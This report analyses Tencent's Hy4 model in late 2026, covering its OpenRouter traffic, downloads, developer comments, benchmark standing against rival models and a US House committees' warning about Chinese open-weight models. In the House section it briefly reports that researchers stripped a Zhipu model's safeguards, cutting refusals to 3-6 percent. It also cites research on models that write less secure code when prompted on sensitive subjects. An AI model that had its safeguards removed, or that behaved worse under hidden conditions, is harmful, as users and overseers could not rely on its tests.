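For the week after, *中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%，是美国的11.9倍* (宋, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, names only five of the top nine models. The growth rates in *全球AI大模型周调用量回落6.75%，TOP 5中国占四席* (温, 2026), published in the same newspaper a week later, imply that the other four were Kimi K3.1 Pro, MiniMax M3.1 Flash and two American models. Hy4 must therefore have ranked below the ninth-placed model, which processed 4.37 trillion tokens. It was outside the top nine again in the week to 6 December.

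Hy4 thus lost more than three quarters of its OpenRouter traffic within two weeks, just as its weights came out. The release of the weights probably had little to do with the drop, since few users could have set up their own servers for Hy4 that quickly, and those who only switched to another host on OpenRouter would still be counted. A likelier cause is Flash, which went on sale on Monday 16 November, four days before the weights came out, at roughly a twelfth of Hy4's standard price for input and a ninth for output.

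Flash's own traffic then fell by 60 percent in a week, so many of these users evidently switch models easily. The 47 percent rise that 宋 reports for flash the week before looks like a mistake, because an increase from 10.2 to 26.6 trillion is a rise of 161 percent. The newspaper may have compared two different models, since 26.6 trillion is 47 percent more than 18.1 trillion, the flagship's figure from two weeks earlier.

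Token counts also overstate how much work a model does. On the preview's six hosts, 92 to 94 percent of the input was cached, probably because much of it came from agents. Customers therefore paid an average of 9 to 11 cents per million input tokens, compared with the usual list price of 83 cents. A few developers running agents all day can generate more traffic than thousands of people asking short questions.

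### Downloads

The reports on Hy4's release don't give its number of downloads, likes or derived models on Hugging Face. The closest figure is for flash, which topped the site's trending list on 20 November with a score of 316, just ahead of a small audio model with 309, according to EconoTimes' *Tencent model tops Hugging Face trending list with score of 316* (2026). The list reflects recent attention, and EconoTimes published its article about four hours before TechNode reported the release of the larger flagship model, so the score doesn't measure interest in the flagship.

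A download count would be only a rough guide to how many people used Hy4. Hugging Face normally counts requests for certain files, often the small configuration file, so a person can add to the count without downloading the 1.5 TB of weights. A company may be counted many times if its servers download the model again at every restart, and a host that serves a million customers may be counted once if it downloads the model only once. The main repository's count also leaves out copies downloaded from ModelScope or GitCode and compressed versions that other people publish.

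Derived models are better evidence of use because making one takes work. The preview had compressed versions from qtum and AngelSlim, but nothing comparable seems to have appeared for the final Hy4 in its first two weeks. Its image encoder may have delayed compressed versions, or people with home machines may have preferred flash.

### What developers wrote

Named developers left few comments on Tencent's Hugging Face page for the preview, and their views were mixed. The user wugecheng praised Tencent for openly releasing a model with more than 500 billion parameters and hoped the final version would be stronger. That post got five thumbs-up, the most of any on the page. Another user, wikis1314, thought the architecture was only a small advance.

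Other comments were about hardware. mayankiit04 called Hy4 "a big model" now that Qwen and GLM had versions under 300 billion parameters that people could run locally. xjpang85 asked for an FP8 version for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which include the H200.

Several other threads add only test results. In one, zli12321 reported that the preview had solved 15 of 77 tasks on a test of long command-line jobs. Together, the threads contain only a handful of opinions, all about an earlier version. The main recorded complaint about the final model is that its reasoning is too long, which a user raised in Tencent's question session on 21 November.

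### Hy4 and its rivals

Hy4 scored 35 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 46 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to DoNews. That put Hy4 second among Chinese models with public weights. Vals AI's tests had placed it lower, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 as well as Kimi.

Artificial Analysis also gave Hy4 an accuracy of 50 percent and a hallucination rate of 89 percent on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly for which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Out of 100 questions, Hy4 would get 50 right, get about 44 or 45 wrong, and decline to answer only five or six. Tencent's own hallucination figure of 7.2 percent comes from a different test and probably uses a different definition. The AA-Omniscience results are a reason to let Hy4 look things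 up when using it for factual questions.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is better but much more expensive. Tencent put Hy4's cost on Artificial Analysis' tests at $0.78 per task, and DoNews gave $1.98 for Kimi, about two and a half times as much. Agent Arena's figures from early November showed nearly the same ratio. Kimi has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, so it also needs far more hardware. It comes under a custom licence.

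Amazon released Ergo, an American model with downloadable weights, on 1 December, too late for anyone choosing a model in November. The Rundown AI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests, but those results don't show how Ergo compares with Hy4.

The best reason to choose Hy4 was probably that it was a fairly strong model that could read images and run on a single server with eight recent processors. People who paid by the token had less reason to choose it, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost less than half as much at Together AI's prices and did better on the Vals Index. Hy4 flash was cheaper still. Judging by the OpenRouter figures, many developers seem to have reached the same conclusion.

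### The House chairs' report

On 20 November, the day Tencent published Hy4's weights, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned American companies against Chinese open-weight models. The committees, Homeland Security and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, had begun a joint investigation in April (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The press release *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) says they also examined whether American companies had to choose between expensive US models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

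Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes the three companies the chairs used as examples. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support. One assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor programming tool on one from Moonshot AI, which became public only after an outside developer identified the underlying model. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families, defining significant use as at least $5,000 in computing costs per family.

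None of these examples can involve the final Hy4 weights, which came out the same day. The chairs found that companies adopt Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the best in quality, reasons that would also apply to Hy4. The chairs conceded that the United States had no open-weight alternative that matched them on price and performance. In the ranking the chairs used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

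The chairs compare the trend to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They worry that Chinese developers will raise prices or tighten licences once companies depend on their models. They also fear that the models may behave in harmful ways that ordinary tests miss, and that attackers can strip out safeguards. They cite a case in which researchers cut a Zhipu model's refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400. The chairs also object to how some Chinese developers trained their models, citing US agencies' findings that six developers had harvested answers from American models on an industrial scale.

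Their 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions, Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. They also want a standard for recording where a model came from and an American open-weight programme. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supported the warning and told Smalley that companies will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front.

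### What an American host changes

Companies that use these models can reply that an American host keeps their data out of China, which addresses one concern if the host runs the weights on its own machines. Such hosting also protects customers from a sudden shutdown by Tencent.

Buying from an American company doesn't always avoid Tencent Cloud. Vercel's *Tencent Hy4 Preview* lists Tencent Cloud as the only host for Vercel's service, along with Tencent Cloud's terms and privacy policies. OpenRouter also includes Tencent Cloud among the preview's hosts unless the customer excludes it.

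Most of the chairs' other concerns are about the model itself, which doesn't change when it moves to an American server. Airbnb already ran Qwen on infrastructure in the United States, and the chairs still used it as an example of the risk. They cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. A model with that fault would have it on any server, and a company might not notice without testing prompts on those subjects. A host also can't change how the developer obtained its training data.

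The companies have a better case on dependence than the comparison with Huawei suggests. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. That is much easier than replacing equipment on thousands of radio masts. The chairs have a stronger argument when they say that adapted models are hard to trace, as the Cursor case shows. An American copy of Hy4 also doesn't guarantee access to its successor, or access on the same terms.

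The proposed contract ban would apply to Hy4 even on an American host, so a company with federal customers has a reason to keep the model easy to replace. The ban would do little to prevent misuse, because attackers can download the weights and don't need a federal contract.
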